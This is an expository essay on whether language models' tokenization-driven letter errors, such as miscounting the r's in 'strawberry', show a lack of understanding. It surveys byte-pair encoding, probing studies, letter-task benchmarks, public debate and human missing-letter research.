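# Whether tokenization failures reveal anything about language-model understanding

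## Tokens, letter questions and the kinds of understanding in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the user's text into chunks called tokens, often a whole word or a piece of one, and the model receives one number per token instead of reading letter by letter. For years language models made mistakes about letters that few schoolchildren would make, most famously over the number of r's in "strawberry", and people still disagree about what the mistakes show. Some critics take them as proof that the models understand nothing, while others reply that the letters were never in the input. Much of this argument depends on details of how tokenization works, which are easy to get wrong.

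### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to handle rare words in translation. Translation systems of the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle words not on it. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting to choose is the number of merges.

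Their toy example has a dictionary of four words, each with a dot that marks where the word ends:

| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r and · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| l and o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| lo and w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
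| e and r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

Several pairs initially tie at two occurrences, and the algorithm picks one of them. Given the word "lower", which was not in the dictionary, the tokenizer splits it into characters, replays the four merges in order, and ends with two symbols, "low" and "er·". It can therefore represent new words in pieces, while common words end up as a single symbol.

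Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges, usually starting from bytes, which for English means roughly one per letter. They also attach a space to the front of a word, where the toy example put a dot at the end. GPT-2 (2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and GPT-4 had 100,277, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025). Merging shortens the sequence a model has to read. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, so a model that read single letters would have about four times as many items to process for the same page. Some models read bytes, but *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observed that all the leading models still relied on tokens.

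### What GPT-4o receives

Take the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" and GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The tokenizer turns the question into eight numbers:

| How | ␣many | ␣R | 's | ␣are | ␣in | ␣strawberry | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5299 | 1991 | 460 | 885 | 553 | 306 | 101830 | 30 |

Only the bottom row goes into the model. Each number is used to look up a list of values in a large table. This list is the token's embedding, and its values were adjusted during training. All further computation starts from the embeddings. The number 101830 has no parts that correspond to letters, and nothing about it connects it to 460, the token for the R that the question asks about, so any link between the two has to come from training.

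The mark ␣ stands for a space. Without the space, the same tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three tokens. With the space and in capitals, the word becomes four. Other tokenizers split it differently. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) shows the older GPT-4 tokenizer splitting it into "str", "aw" and "berry", with token IDs 496, 675 and 15717. Even the most common words vary this way. Simon Willison points out that in GPT-2's vocabulary, "The" is 464 and " the" is 262. These start out as unrelated entries in the model's table, although a reader takes them for the same word.

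### From tokens to an answer

The model's basic operation is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, its last part, the output head, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, write this as a product. For a context $C$ of $m$ tokens, the probability of a particular continuation of $n$ tokens is

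$$p(x_{m+1},\dots,x_{m+n}\mid C)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_\theta(x_{m+t}\mid C,\,x_{m+1},\dots,x_{m+t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for everything the model has learned. The $x$'s are tokens, and this has odd consequences. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and found a probability of 0.98 for " one" as the next token. They then typed one extra space at the end of the prompt. The probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the likeliest continuation now began "ills of the world". In GPT-2's training text a space almost always comes fused to the following word, so a loose space followed by "one" is a sequence the model has hardly ever met. It would be strange to conclude that GPT-2 did not have the proverb.

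A model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate text first, which is called step-by-step or chain-of-thought reasoning. Many recent models do this by default, and OpenAI notes that its reasoning models produce such tokens internally, without showing them in the answer. The written steps join the context, so every later prediction can draw on them. This helps with questions about letters. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe a test with ".DefaultCellStyle", a string from programming code that is a single token for GPT-4. GPT-4 said the string contains three l's (there are four) and produced a jumble when asked to reverse it without tools. It reversed the string correctly when told to print the characters with spaces between them, which made each character a separate token, and then reverse that list.

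### The kinds of letter task

A letter task is any question whose answer depends on the letters of a word. Counting is the best known kind, but there are others, and models do not find them equally hard. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, built a large test of counting and locating from strings of four to ten characters and gave it to seven models of the GPT-4o generation:

| Task | Example | Answer | GPT-4o | Average |
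|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | s in "mississippi" | 4 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Locate the first occurrence | e in "cheese" | 2 | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Locate the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon" | 7 | 63.1% | 32.4% |

So the strawberry question belongs to the easiest kind on the list. The models did much worse at locating a letter, but the test numbers positions from zero, as programmers do, and some of the errors may come from that convention rather than from failing to locate the letter. Any single percentage may also be unreliable. Xu and Ma also asked GPT-4o how many different letters a word has, using different words and a different wording of the question, and it scored 89.2%, nearly 24 points above its figure in the table.

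Spelling a word out is a different task, and models do it well. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed four mid-sized models three examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got every letter right for 94.4% of its tokens. Amber, the weakest of the four, did so for 58.9%. Reversing a word, as in the ".DefaultCellStyle" test, requires the same letters in an order that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

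### How a model learns spellings it never receives

The training text helps explain how a spelling score can reach 94% when token 101830 has no letters in it. People spell words out with hyphens or spaces, which makes each letter a separate token. They also write crossword clues and anagrams, put lists in alphabetical order, make typing errors, and write program code that cuts a word at a given letter and records what is left.

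Itzhak and Levy (2021) first measured this result, in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are now old models. They trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from a model's internal values, to spell tokens from their embeddings. After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe was tested on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of them exactly from GPT-2's embeddings and 31.8% from RoBERTa's, but none from random vectors. Some of this success came from similar tokens in the training set, since a probe that has learned "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close neighbours and words with the same root from the training set, the scores fell by about half, to 16.5% and 17.7%, which is still high given that embeddings contain no letters.

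Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, used probes for an easier task, detecting whether a token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, the largest model they studied, they reported a score of 93.7, where guessing gives about 50. According to Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, that score holds only for the letter z. Over the whole alphabet, they measured 88% for GPT-J, or 84% after preventing the probe from exploiting token length (a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter), so the finding still holds, though at a lower level.

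Both early studies looked only at embeddings, which hold just part of the information about a token's spelling. Hiraoka and Inui could identify a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time in three of their four models, but did steadily worse on later letters, even when the model spelled the token correctly. The network's later layers rebuild the rest, so an embedding probe gives something like a lower bound on what the whole model can spell.

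Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that language models learn spelling because tokenizers split related words inconsistently. In the GPT tokenizer, " dictionary" with its leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary". The plural becomes "diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimate that a long word like this appears in more than 200 different splits, counting variants and typos, in one sixth of the Pile, a large public training corpus. To predict well, a model has to treat all of these as more or less the same word. It could memorise each pairing, but learning the spelling covers them all, including splits that were not in its training data. They tested the idea on very simple word-vector models by re-splitting a random share of the words during training. The probe's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when 5% of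 words were re-split, but fell to 62.3 at 50%. The effect is small, and they present it as a proof of concept.

The tokenizer itself is a more surprising source of information about letters. Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model on about ten billion tokens of web text, and their probe correctly judged whether a token contained a given letter 66.7% of the time. They then replaced every letter in the corpus at random, leaving no words, and trained again. They expected 50% but got 58.2%. If the tokenizer merges two letters early, those letters seldom end up next to each other across a token boundary, so the order of tokens carries some information about the letters at their edges. In a follow-up with a tokenizer of their own design, the score on random letters was 62.4%, and it fell to 50.1% when they shuffled the tokens to destroy that pattern.

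A word's meaning and grammar also give information about its letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that can recognise an adverb can guess that it probably contains a y. Sato and Sasano gave every token a random new spelling and kept it fixed throughout the corpus. This left the grammar intact but removed the link between spelling and meaning, and the probe's score dropped from 66.7% to 53.8%.

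### What "understanding" could mean here

People who argue over letter errors use "understanding" for at least three different abilities. The first is knowing what words mean, for example that a strawberry is a soft red fruit and that "strawberry blonde" describes a hair color. The second is knowing how words are spelled. The third is general reasoning, such as following a procedure to its end or noticing that a conclusion does not follow.

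Spelling is less closely tied to meaning than the other kinds of understanding in dispute. Kaushal and Mahowald call it a property of language "not explicitly tied to meaning", since nothing about dogs requires the letters D-O-G. The separation is not perfect, as the adverbs show, and there is some disagreement about whether spelling information helps a model with language more generally. Itzhak and Levy added spelling to a model's embeddings before training and found that within 1,000 training steps it made practically no difference to how well the model predicted text. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling to the embeddings improved results on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with letters. Even so, an improvement from extra spelling information does not establish that a model without it lacks the meanings.

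Letter tasks are hard to interpret as evidence because they require all three abilities at once. To answer the strawberry question, a model has to understand the question, produce the spelling of a word it received as the number 101830, and then go through the letters and keep a tally. A wrong count looks the same whichever ability failed. Uzan and Pinter note the gap between models' performance on tasks that require a deep command of language and their failures on menial ones like this. Critics draw conclusions about meaning or reasoning from the menial failures. That inference requires a letter error to be more than a failure to produce or use a spelling, so we need to establish which of the three abilities the error bears on.

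## Counting the r's in "strawberry": two readings of one wrong answer

"Strawberry" has three r's. In the summer of 2024, people who asked a chatbot to count them, whether OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, usually got the answer "two". Anyone could check this, so screenshots spread quickly on social media. By late August the technology press was covering the story, for example in TechCrunch's *Why AI can’t spell ‘strawberry’* (2024). It helped that reporters had heard of an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had been showing off the strawberries in his garden.

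Chatbots' replies to corrections were often odder than their first answers. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several examples. The novelist John Scalzi complained that you could argue a chatbot into answering three, ask again in the same conversation, and get the wrong number again. In an exchange from the magazine Inc., a user went through the word piece by piece and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that the user had cleverly split up the word, but that the actual letters still included only two. A month later, Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024) quoted a reply in which ChatGPT spelled the word one letter per line, correctly placed the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, and gave the total as two. That reply came from an online comment thread, so somebody may have made it up.

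The errors were inconsistent. One reader of the blog found that "raspberry" and "loganberry" came out right. Another got the answer "one" from GPT-3.5, an older model, and could then get it to accept higher numbers, one at a time, up to seven. By December 2024 ChatGPT answered correctly when the question was long and formal, but still gave "two" for "How many Rs are in strawberry?", according to a reader's comment under Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024). OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT now got "strawberry" right, but Phonandroid's *ChatGPT sait enfin combien il y a de "r" dans le mot "fraise"* (2026) reported that a user promptly replied with a screenshot of ChatGPT counting one r in "cranberry".

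### The no-understanding reading

Some people thought this error settled what language models are. Chinmay Jog, a machine learning engineer at Pangiam, wrote in VentureBeat that the letter-counting test shows that the models are pattern-matching programs and not "intelligence" capable of understanding or reasoning. According to the TechCrunch article, the failure was a sign of a larger truth, that these systems don't have brains. A commenter on Language Log said they were exactly as intelligent as Eliza, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' sentences back into questions.

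None of these writers sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. Counting the r's in "strawberry" is trivial.
2. Anyone who understands words and knows how to count can do it.
3. Language models fail at it.
4. So language models do not understand words, or do not understand counting.
5. When they succeed at harder things, such as writing essays or solving equations, they must be imitating their training text.

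This is the no-understanding reading of letter errors. Nobody disputes that the task is trivial for a literate adult, and hardly anybody disputed that the models of 2024 failed it. One Language Log commenter, PeterB, did suggest that "two" was a sensible answer, because somebody who asks about the r's in "strawberry" probably wants to know whether "berry" takes one r or two. But another commenter, Jonathan Smith, had just asked ChatGPT to count the r's in a string of random letters, where nobody would need spelling help, and it answered seven when there were six. In the Inc. exchange, too, ChatGPT explicitly said that "two" was the count of the actual letters. PeterB may still be right about where the number came from, since people who answer spelling questions online do write "two r's", and a model could have picked the phrase up from them.

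The problem is the second premise, that understanding words and counting is enough. Bill Benzon, commenting on Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024), proposed thinking of language models as illiterate, "though in an odd sort of way". Someone who has never learned to read can describe the taste of strawberries and count them into a bowl without knowing how many r's the word has. The premise therefore has to include knowledge of the spelling, which makes it much more plausible, but then a wrong answer no longer shows which ability failed. Concluding that the model "does not understand words" requires a further reason for ruling out ignorance of the spelling.

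Jog's own article provides material for a reply to his argument. He explains tokenization and grants that a model that looked at individual letters might not have this problem. He also suggests asking ChatGPT to count the r's using Python, which will most likely produce the right answer. To do this, the model has to write a program that counts a letter in a word, give it the right letter and word, and treat "strawberry" as a word to examine rather than a fruit. If the same model does all this correctly when the user mentions Python, then misunderstanding the question is a poor explanation for its failure when the user doesn't. If writing the program also counts as pattern-matching, then pattern-matching includes working out what the question means, and it is hard to see what the model still lacks.

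Later evidence has weakened the fifth step, about imitation, the most. The American magazine The Argument pointed out that by 2026 models were solving historic problems in mathematics while still miscounting letters. The training text contained no solutions to those problems for the models to imitate. The models no doubt recombine pieces of known proofs, as a defender of this step could say, but mathematicians do too, and a wrong count of r's doesn't show that the two are different.

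A critic quoted in Analytics India Magazine reached the same conclusion more directly, arguing that tokenization turns words into numbers at a very early stage and that whatever meaning we attribute to the words is quickly lost. This argument doesn't depend on letter errors, and it applies too broadly. Every computer stores text as numbers, including one running a Python program that counts the r's correctly, and a model that read single letters would also receive numbers. Whether a system has the meaning of a word depends on what it does with those numbers.

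### Narrower conclusions about letters and reliability

It is possible to drop the sweeping claim and keep a smaller one. Shin and Kaneko (2024), in *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, argued only for what their title states. They gave four models six letter tasks, with 100 prompts for each, then gave them the same six tasks one level up, with whole words in place of letters. For example, a model had to replace every h in a sentence with x, or replace every "the" with X. People did all the tasks as well, and never scored below 97 out of 100 on any of them. The models' scores, averaged here over GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B, were:

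| Task | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Find the words that contain a letter (or the sentences that contain a word) | 57 | 92 |
| Insert at a given position | 34 | 65 |
| Delete at a given position | 33 | 56 |
| Replace every occurrence | 57 | 99 |
| Rearrange | 91 | 96 |
| Count | 58 | 95 |

The scores for rearranging and counting are percentages of correct answers. The other scores penalise both wrong and missing items. Shin and Kaneko concluded that the models "utterly fail" to show that they understand how characters make up words.

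The results are more mixed. Replacing is the cleanest comparison, because the instruction is the same for words and letters and involves no positions or arithmetic. The models replaced words almost perfectly but scored only a little over half on letters, so they evidently knew what "replace all occurrences" means. Counting showed a similar gap, with scores of 95 for words and 58 for letters. Both results fit the idea that the models could do the operation but could not get at the letters.

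When inserting and deleting, however, the models did badly with words too. Asked to remove the third word from a sentence that began "The Renaissance was a period", GPT-4 removed "Renaissance". A common word is typically one token, so tokenization didn't hide the words from the model. Shin and Kaneko noticed this and suggested that tokenization may not be the whole cause, and that something more fundamental is wrong with how developers train the models. At the least, these models had trouble with numbered positions, for words as well as letters.

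The score of 91% for rearranging is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models have no grasp of composition. A correct answer had to use every letter of the original word the right number of times, though it did not have to be a real word. Shin and Kaneko suspect that the models had seen many anagrams online, and they report that the models struggled with long and unfamiliar words. GPT-4's anagram of "supercalifragilistic" was the same word without its first s. This is a fair reason to interpret the 91% cautiously. But if a model has learned from anagrams which letters belong to "spice", it has learned something about the word's composition, so "utterly fail" is too strong.

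Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *StringLLM*, reached a similar verdict with a much larger test. They wrote 1,511 tasks on strings, which are sequences of characters of any kind, and found that GPT-4o, left to choose its own method, got 45% right on average. Tokenization, they concluded, leaves models without a "fundamental understanding of strings". They also had people do the tasks by hand, and the results are worth separating by type of string:

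| Type of string | People, by hand | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in many languages | 42% | 43% |
| Hashes (jumbles of letters and digits that computers generate) | 96% | 49% |
| Random printable characters | 94% | 44% |

The people were excellent at two types and slightly worse than GPT-4o at the third. Wang and colleagues explain that the participants could not always tell where one character ended and the next began in a script they didn't read, such as Arabic. When they used Python to split the text, they scored 98% on the same sentences. So a person's score on these tasks can fall by more than half just because the characters are hard to make out, even though the person understands strings as well as before. Nobody would say that the participants lacked a fundamental understanding of strings, and the same caution ought to apply to GPT-4o. Its low scores on hashes still need explaining,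 though, because its tokens there contain several characters but usually fewer than in ordinary text.

Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote several of the Language Log posts, drew the most modest conclusion, which was about trust. In December 2024 he asked GPT-4o how many e's are in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. There are 50. GPT-4o went through the sentence word by word, left out some words, counted three e's in "becomes" and two in "dissolve", and gave a total of 56, although its own counts added up to 55. When he asked again, it wrote a short program and got 50. Later that month Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, counted four h's in the same sentence and then 17. There are 27, though a reader who counted by hand found 16. Grok also miscounted the words "the" and "of".

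Liberman wrote that counting letters is obviously "not a key criterion of intelligence", but that a confident false count is hardly a sign of brilliance either. In Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025), he advised people to be careful about trusting AI systems with any task that involves counting. His evidence supports that advice for the models he tried, and the advice doesn't depend on a theory of understanding. Some of his examples are hard to blame on hidden letters, because skipped words, a wrong sum and a miscount of "the" are not letter errors.

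### The perceptual-limit reading

The other camp starts from the same facts about tokens. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding for the word "the" but does not know about the letters T, H and E. Yuval, a commenter on Language Log, wrote that tokenization is the root cause and that the model is completing text, not counting. If its training has not pushed it towards the correct count for a given word, he argued, it makes up a number. Another commenter, Mark Johnson, found it surprising that models can spell at all.

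Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A language model receives token numbers, and the letters of a word are not in its input.
2. The right answer to a letter question depends on the letters.
3. No system can reliably report what it does not receive, however much it understands.
4. So a model that understood language well would make letter errors, and so would a model that understood nothing.
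5. So letter errors are no evidence about understanding either way.

This is the perceptual-limit reading. Its defenders explain it with comparisons to people, some better than others. One comparison is with the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. You can recognise a friend's face without being able to say which cells responded to it, and nobody thinks this shows that you did not recognise your friend. The comparison illustrates premise 3 well enough, but people never learn the state of their retinal cells from any other source. Language models do learn spellings from their training text, as the high spelling scores of models like Llama show, so letters are not inaccessible to them in the same way.

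A model that received text one character at a time would have no trouble with "strawberry", but it would face the same problem if asked how many brush strokes are in 罐, the Chinese character for a jar, because strokes are smaller than characters just as letters are smaller than tokens. The participants in the test by Wang and colleagues were in a related position when they worked by hand on scripts they could not read. Every way of dividing text hides some detail, so a test-writer can always ask about something smaller than the units the model receives.

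FastML compares the strawberry question to asking how many e's there are in "77". You see two digits and no letters, so you have to say "seventy-seven" to yourself, spell it, and count four. Hearing a word is much the same. A friend asked aloud how many r's are in "strawberry" hears sounds rather than letters, but will usually get it right after a moment's thought.

These last two comparisons are the closest to what happens in a language model, and they also fit the perceptual-limit reading least well. In both cases, people answer correctly without being given the letters, because they know the spelling and know that they need it. If a model also knows the spelling, the absence of letters from its input cannot fully explain its error.

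### Palindromes without letters

In *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues developed the perceptual-limit idea at more length than anyone in the strawberry debate. They distinguish two kinds of information that come with a word. Diegetic information, named after the film-studies term for what exists inside the world of a story, is the word's meaning and use. Supradiegetic information is about its physical form, the shapes of its letters and the sounds of its syllables. People nearly always get both kinds together, but ChatGPT gets almost entirely diegetic information because nothing in its input has a shape or a sound.

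To show the consequences they gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a list of 14 strings and asked which were palindromes, meaning that they read the same in both directions. They also asked which would look symmetrical if folded. Some of the strings were single letters, which are palindromes automatically. The interesting rows are these:

| String | Palindrome? | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after a discussion of symmetry |
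|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIHIO | yes | no | yes | no |
| DARAR | no | yes | yes | no |
| DARAD | yes | no | yes | no |

Both models correctly judged whether the other 11 strings were palindromes. ChatGPT scored 11 out of 14 and GPT-4 scored 13, which fell to 12 after Zimmerman and colleagues had guided it through a number puzzle about the shapes of digits. These scores don't establish much, because there were so few strings and the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. The mistakes are still suggestive, because DARAR contains the same letters as RADAR, and a system that represented the letters of a string but did not reliably represent their order might well confuse the two.

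Folding a word in half depends on how the word looks, so a text model could hardly be expected to do it well, but whether a string is a palindrome depends only on the order of its letters, which a blind person could work out from the spelling. Zimmerman and colleagues note that ChatGPT could define a palindrome and spell DARAR, which was enough to work out that DARAR is not one, since its first and last letters differ. They offer two explanations for the error. It could be a failure to reason from what the model already had, or people may rely on sight for this task far more than they realise, so that doing it without sight is harder than it seems. Although theirs is the fullest statement of the perceptual-limit reading, they don't choose between these explanations, and their experiment can't distinguish them.

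They also regard ChatGPT's failure to recognise that it lacks this information as more serious in practice than the lack itself. They gave it names in Sumerian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia, and then the same names with some signs removed. ChatGPT's descriptions hardly changed, and the second time it seemed to be describing the removed signs. Most people in that position would notice that they were unsure and say so. ChatGPT could produce such a disclaimer, since it told users that it cannot perceive sound, but it didn't do so for shapes.

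ChatGPT was also overconfident in the strawberry conversations. A friend who could not remember how to spell "strawberry" would hesitate, but ChatGPT answered "two", and when the user in the Inc. exchange showed it the three r's, it explained them away. Tokenization hides the letters from the model, which explains the wrong count but not the confidence. A critic can fairly say that the models of 2024 had a poor grasp of their own limits, though that is a different defect from not knowing what "strawberry" means.

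### Memorising the count or knowing the spelling

Defenders of the perceptual-limit reading have sometimes overstated it. An essay posted online in 2025 originally claimed that GPT-4o could answer the strawberry question only if it had memorised that its token for "strawberry" contains three r's. If this were right, every correct count would be a separately memorised fact, and a wrong count would mean only that the model had not memorised the relevant fact.

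Readers objected that models know more than that. A model asked to write "strawberry" out letter by letter will do so, and can then count what it has written. One reader demonstrated this with GPT-3.5, which was already old, by telling it to put one letter on each line and keep a running count of the r's. The model put its note about the first r beside the next letter, a, but it spelled the word correctly and ended on three. The same reader got GPT-3.5 to reverse "riedenheit", a fragment of German words that the essay had cited as a token ChatGPT could not handle. The prompt for this had seven explicit steps, starting with inventing longer words that contain the fragment. Another reader pointed out that a model doesn't need to have seen anyone count the r's in "strawberry", since it could work out the spelling from indirect clues in its training text.

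The author accepted part of this and made the claim much weaker. In the revised version, a model could have memorised the word's spelling, or something else that would lead it to the right answer, but it cannot count the characters in its input because the input contains none. That is true, but it allows that a model may have the spelling, be able to count, and still answer "two". Some readers thought this was happening, and that the model had the knowledge but did not use it unless the prompt told it to. One said that the model answers straight away because it does not treat the question as hard.

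The third premise of the perceptual-limit reading, that a system cannot report what it does not receive, therefore needs a qualification. A system can report information it does not receive if it has learned that information some other way and can apply it to the question. Having learned it is not always enough. The models that Hiraoka and Inui tested could spell tokens but struggled with harder questions about the letters inside them.

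The article in The Argument disputes an explanation its author had heard, that a model miscounts when it is not familiar enough with a token. The author objected that "strawberry" is a very common word, so its tokens must be familiar however the tokenizer splits it. One answer is that a model may see a word a million times in recipes but very seldom see it spelled out, so it can learn how the word is used without learning its letters. But common words are also the ones people spell out most often, and models do spell them well. The objection is therefore a good one against the idea that the model hasn't learned the letters of "strawberry", but it doesn't address the idea that the model has learned the spelling and fails to use it.

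Liberman made a similar point to Yuval in December 2024. He wrote that repeating that ChatGPT reads tokens does not explain why it fails at a task it can sometimes do correctly. Yuval replied that nobody is steering the model towards the correct method. By default it continues the text, and it needs dedicated training to recognise that a question calls for a program or some other tool. Yuval added that OpenAI had more important things to train it for. This is a plausible account of OpenAI's priorities in 2024, but in giving it Yuval also concedes that the remaining problem was how the model chooses a method, and no longer only how it receives text.

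### What each reading predicts

So far, the same wrong answer fits all of these accounts, and collecting more wrong answers would not help us choose between them. However, the accounts predict different results when the conditions change. The table gives the simplest form of each prediction, with a separate column for the possibility raised in the argument over memorising.

| Test | The model does not understand words or counting | The letters are hidden from it | It knows the spelling but does not use it |
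|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the letters separately, as in "s t r a w b e r r y" | It still miscounts | It counts correctly | It counts correctly |
| Read the model's internal state while it answers | No correct count there | No correct count there | The spelling is there, and possibly the count |
| Replace the tokenizer with one that passes on single letters or bytes, and train a new model | It still miscounts | It counts correctly | It counts correctly |

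The first test, putting spaces between the letters, is the easiest to try. When legoktm did this in August 2024, ChatGPT answered three, though legoktm had found the trick unreliable before. A single success is weak evidence, since some versions of ChatGPT gave three for the intact word some of the time. A proper test needs many words and a comparison with the same words unsplit. Even if a model did well on that test, defenders of the no-understanding reading could say that it has seen people count separated letters and is imitating them. But if they attribute every success to imitation, they can no longer claim that the model failed a test it could have passed.

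A bad result would not be decisive either. If a model miscounts letters that it receives one by one, then tokenization is not the only problem, but the other problem might be specific, such as losing track in a long list. Xu and Ma discuss several popular explanations of miscounting besides tokenization, including the models' architecture and training data, and these could act together.

Researchers usually read the internal state by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recover a fact such as "three r's". Neither of the original readings predicts that a probe would find the correct count inside a model that answers "two". That result would mean that the model had access to the letters and counted them correctly, and that the error arose somewhere between the count and the answer. However, a probe can sometimes recover information that the model doesn't use, so a researcher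 who finds a count must also test whether changing it changes the answer.

Replacing the tokenizer is the most direct way to test whether tokenization causes the error, but also the most expensive, because a model has to learn to read its input during training. Wang and colleagues tried a shortcut, feeding strings one character at a time to models trained on ordinary tokens, and scores fell. They attribute the drop to effectively giving the model a different tokenizer from the one it trained with. A fair test compares two models of similar size, trained on similar text, with one reading tokens and the other bytes. The no-understanding reading predicts that both will make about as many letter errors. The perceptual-limit reading predicts that the byte-level model will make far fewer, but do no better on tasks unrelated to letters.

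## People who miss letters and speech sounds

Both readings of the strawberry error depend on assumptions about people. One assumes that anyone who can count and understands a word can count its letters. The other assumes that a model is in the same position as a person who can't describe the signals from their own eyes. Psychologists were testing people on tasks like these long before chatbots, mostly to find out how people read and whether they hear speech as a series of separate sounds. Their results are strong evidence against the first assumption but only partly support the second.

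### Readers who miss the t in "the"

A well-known puzzle asks how many f's there are in a sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study" and ends "combined with the experience of many years". There are six, but most people see only four or five, according to *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters* (Schindler, 1978). For *Count the F's*, a page on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's website, people had one chance to count the f's in almost the same sentence. In 1998, 36% of 66 people answered six and 24% answered three. In 1999, 32% of another 50 people answered six and 30% answered three. You get three if you count every f except the ones in "of".

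The f in "of" sounds like a v, and sound affects how often people miss a letter. In 1966 D. W. J. Corcoran had people cross out every e in a passage of prose. According to Corcoran (1967), *Acoustic Factor in Proof Reading*, they missed 4% of the pronounced e's, 15% of the silent ones and 32% of the e's in "the". But people do pronounce the e in "the", so sound can't be the whole explanation. People who look for a letter while reading are especially likely to miss it in very common words, which psychologists call the missing-letter effect.

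Alice Healy found the same thing with t's in 1976. According to Schindler, the word "the" contained 28% of the t's in her 100-word passage but 62% of the t's that readers overlooked. Readers therefore missed a t in "the" about four times as often as a t anywhere else. Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino (1998) point out that readers find the t more easily in "rather", which contains the same three letters in a row, so the letter sequence isn't the difficulty.

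Schindler's own experiment was larger. He gave 200 students ten passages of 60 words each and had them circle every occurrence of a given letter, with a different letter for each passage. Half of each student's passages were ordinary prose, and in the other half he had scrambled the word order. He then separated function words, such as "of", "the" and "is", which mostly do grammatical work, from content words, which carry most of the meaning. The students missed these shares of the letters:

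| | Ordinary prose | Scrambled prose |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | 13.65% | 11.07% |
| Content words | 2.83% | 3.41% |

When the text made sense, the students got slightly better at finding letters in content words but slightly worse at finding them in function words, so understanding a passage doesn't always help people see its letters. Schindler also found that, in 40 words containing the letter at least twice, students missed the second occurrence more often than the first. He suggests that they may have stopped searching a word once they had found one. The chatbots' missing r is a similar error, though the cause is presumably different.

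### Why common words hide their letters

*The extraction of phrase structure during reading* (Koriat and Greenberg, 1994) sets out in detail Healy's explanation that people read in units of several sizes at once, from letters and groups of letters to words and phrases. The more familiar a unit is, the faster a reader recognises it. A practised reader often recognises "the" as a whole and moves on before finishing with its letters, even though they reached the eye. If this is right, better readers should miss more letters in common words, because they read in larger units. Koriat and Greenberg report that the effect does grow with reading proficiency, so this kind of letter error is partly a sign of skill.

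Koriat and Greenberg instead think readers miss letters in function words because they use those words early on to work out the structure of a sentence, then attend less to them as they turn to its meaning. Some of the best evidence for this comes from French, where "or" can mean either "whereas" or "gold", and the two uses are about equally common. Readers miss the r more often when the word means "whereas", as Laplante, Geraghty and colleagues (2023) note in *Aural and Written Language Elicit the Same Processes*. The letters are identical, so the word's role in the sentence must matter. Familiarity matters too, since readers miss more t's in "time" and "cost" than in "tine" and "cyst". Laplante and colleagues favour a model in which a reader's attention leaves a word sooner when it is common or a function word. In all of these accounts, people miss letters as a side effect of reading well,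 so it isn't necessary to choose between them here.

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not report how well the readers understood the text, but Laplante and colleagues did. Of their 72 French-speaking students, 36 read two texts and circled a target letter, while the other 36 listened to recordings and pressed a key whenever they heard the matching speech sound. Both groups missed more targets in function words and in common words, and the listeners missed more than the readers. Both groups answered about 80% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

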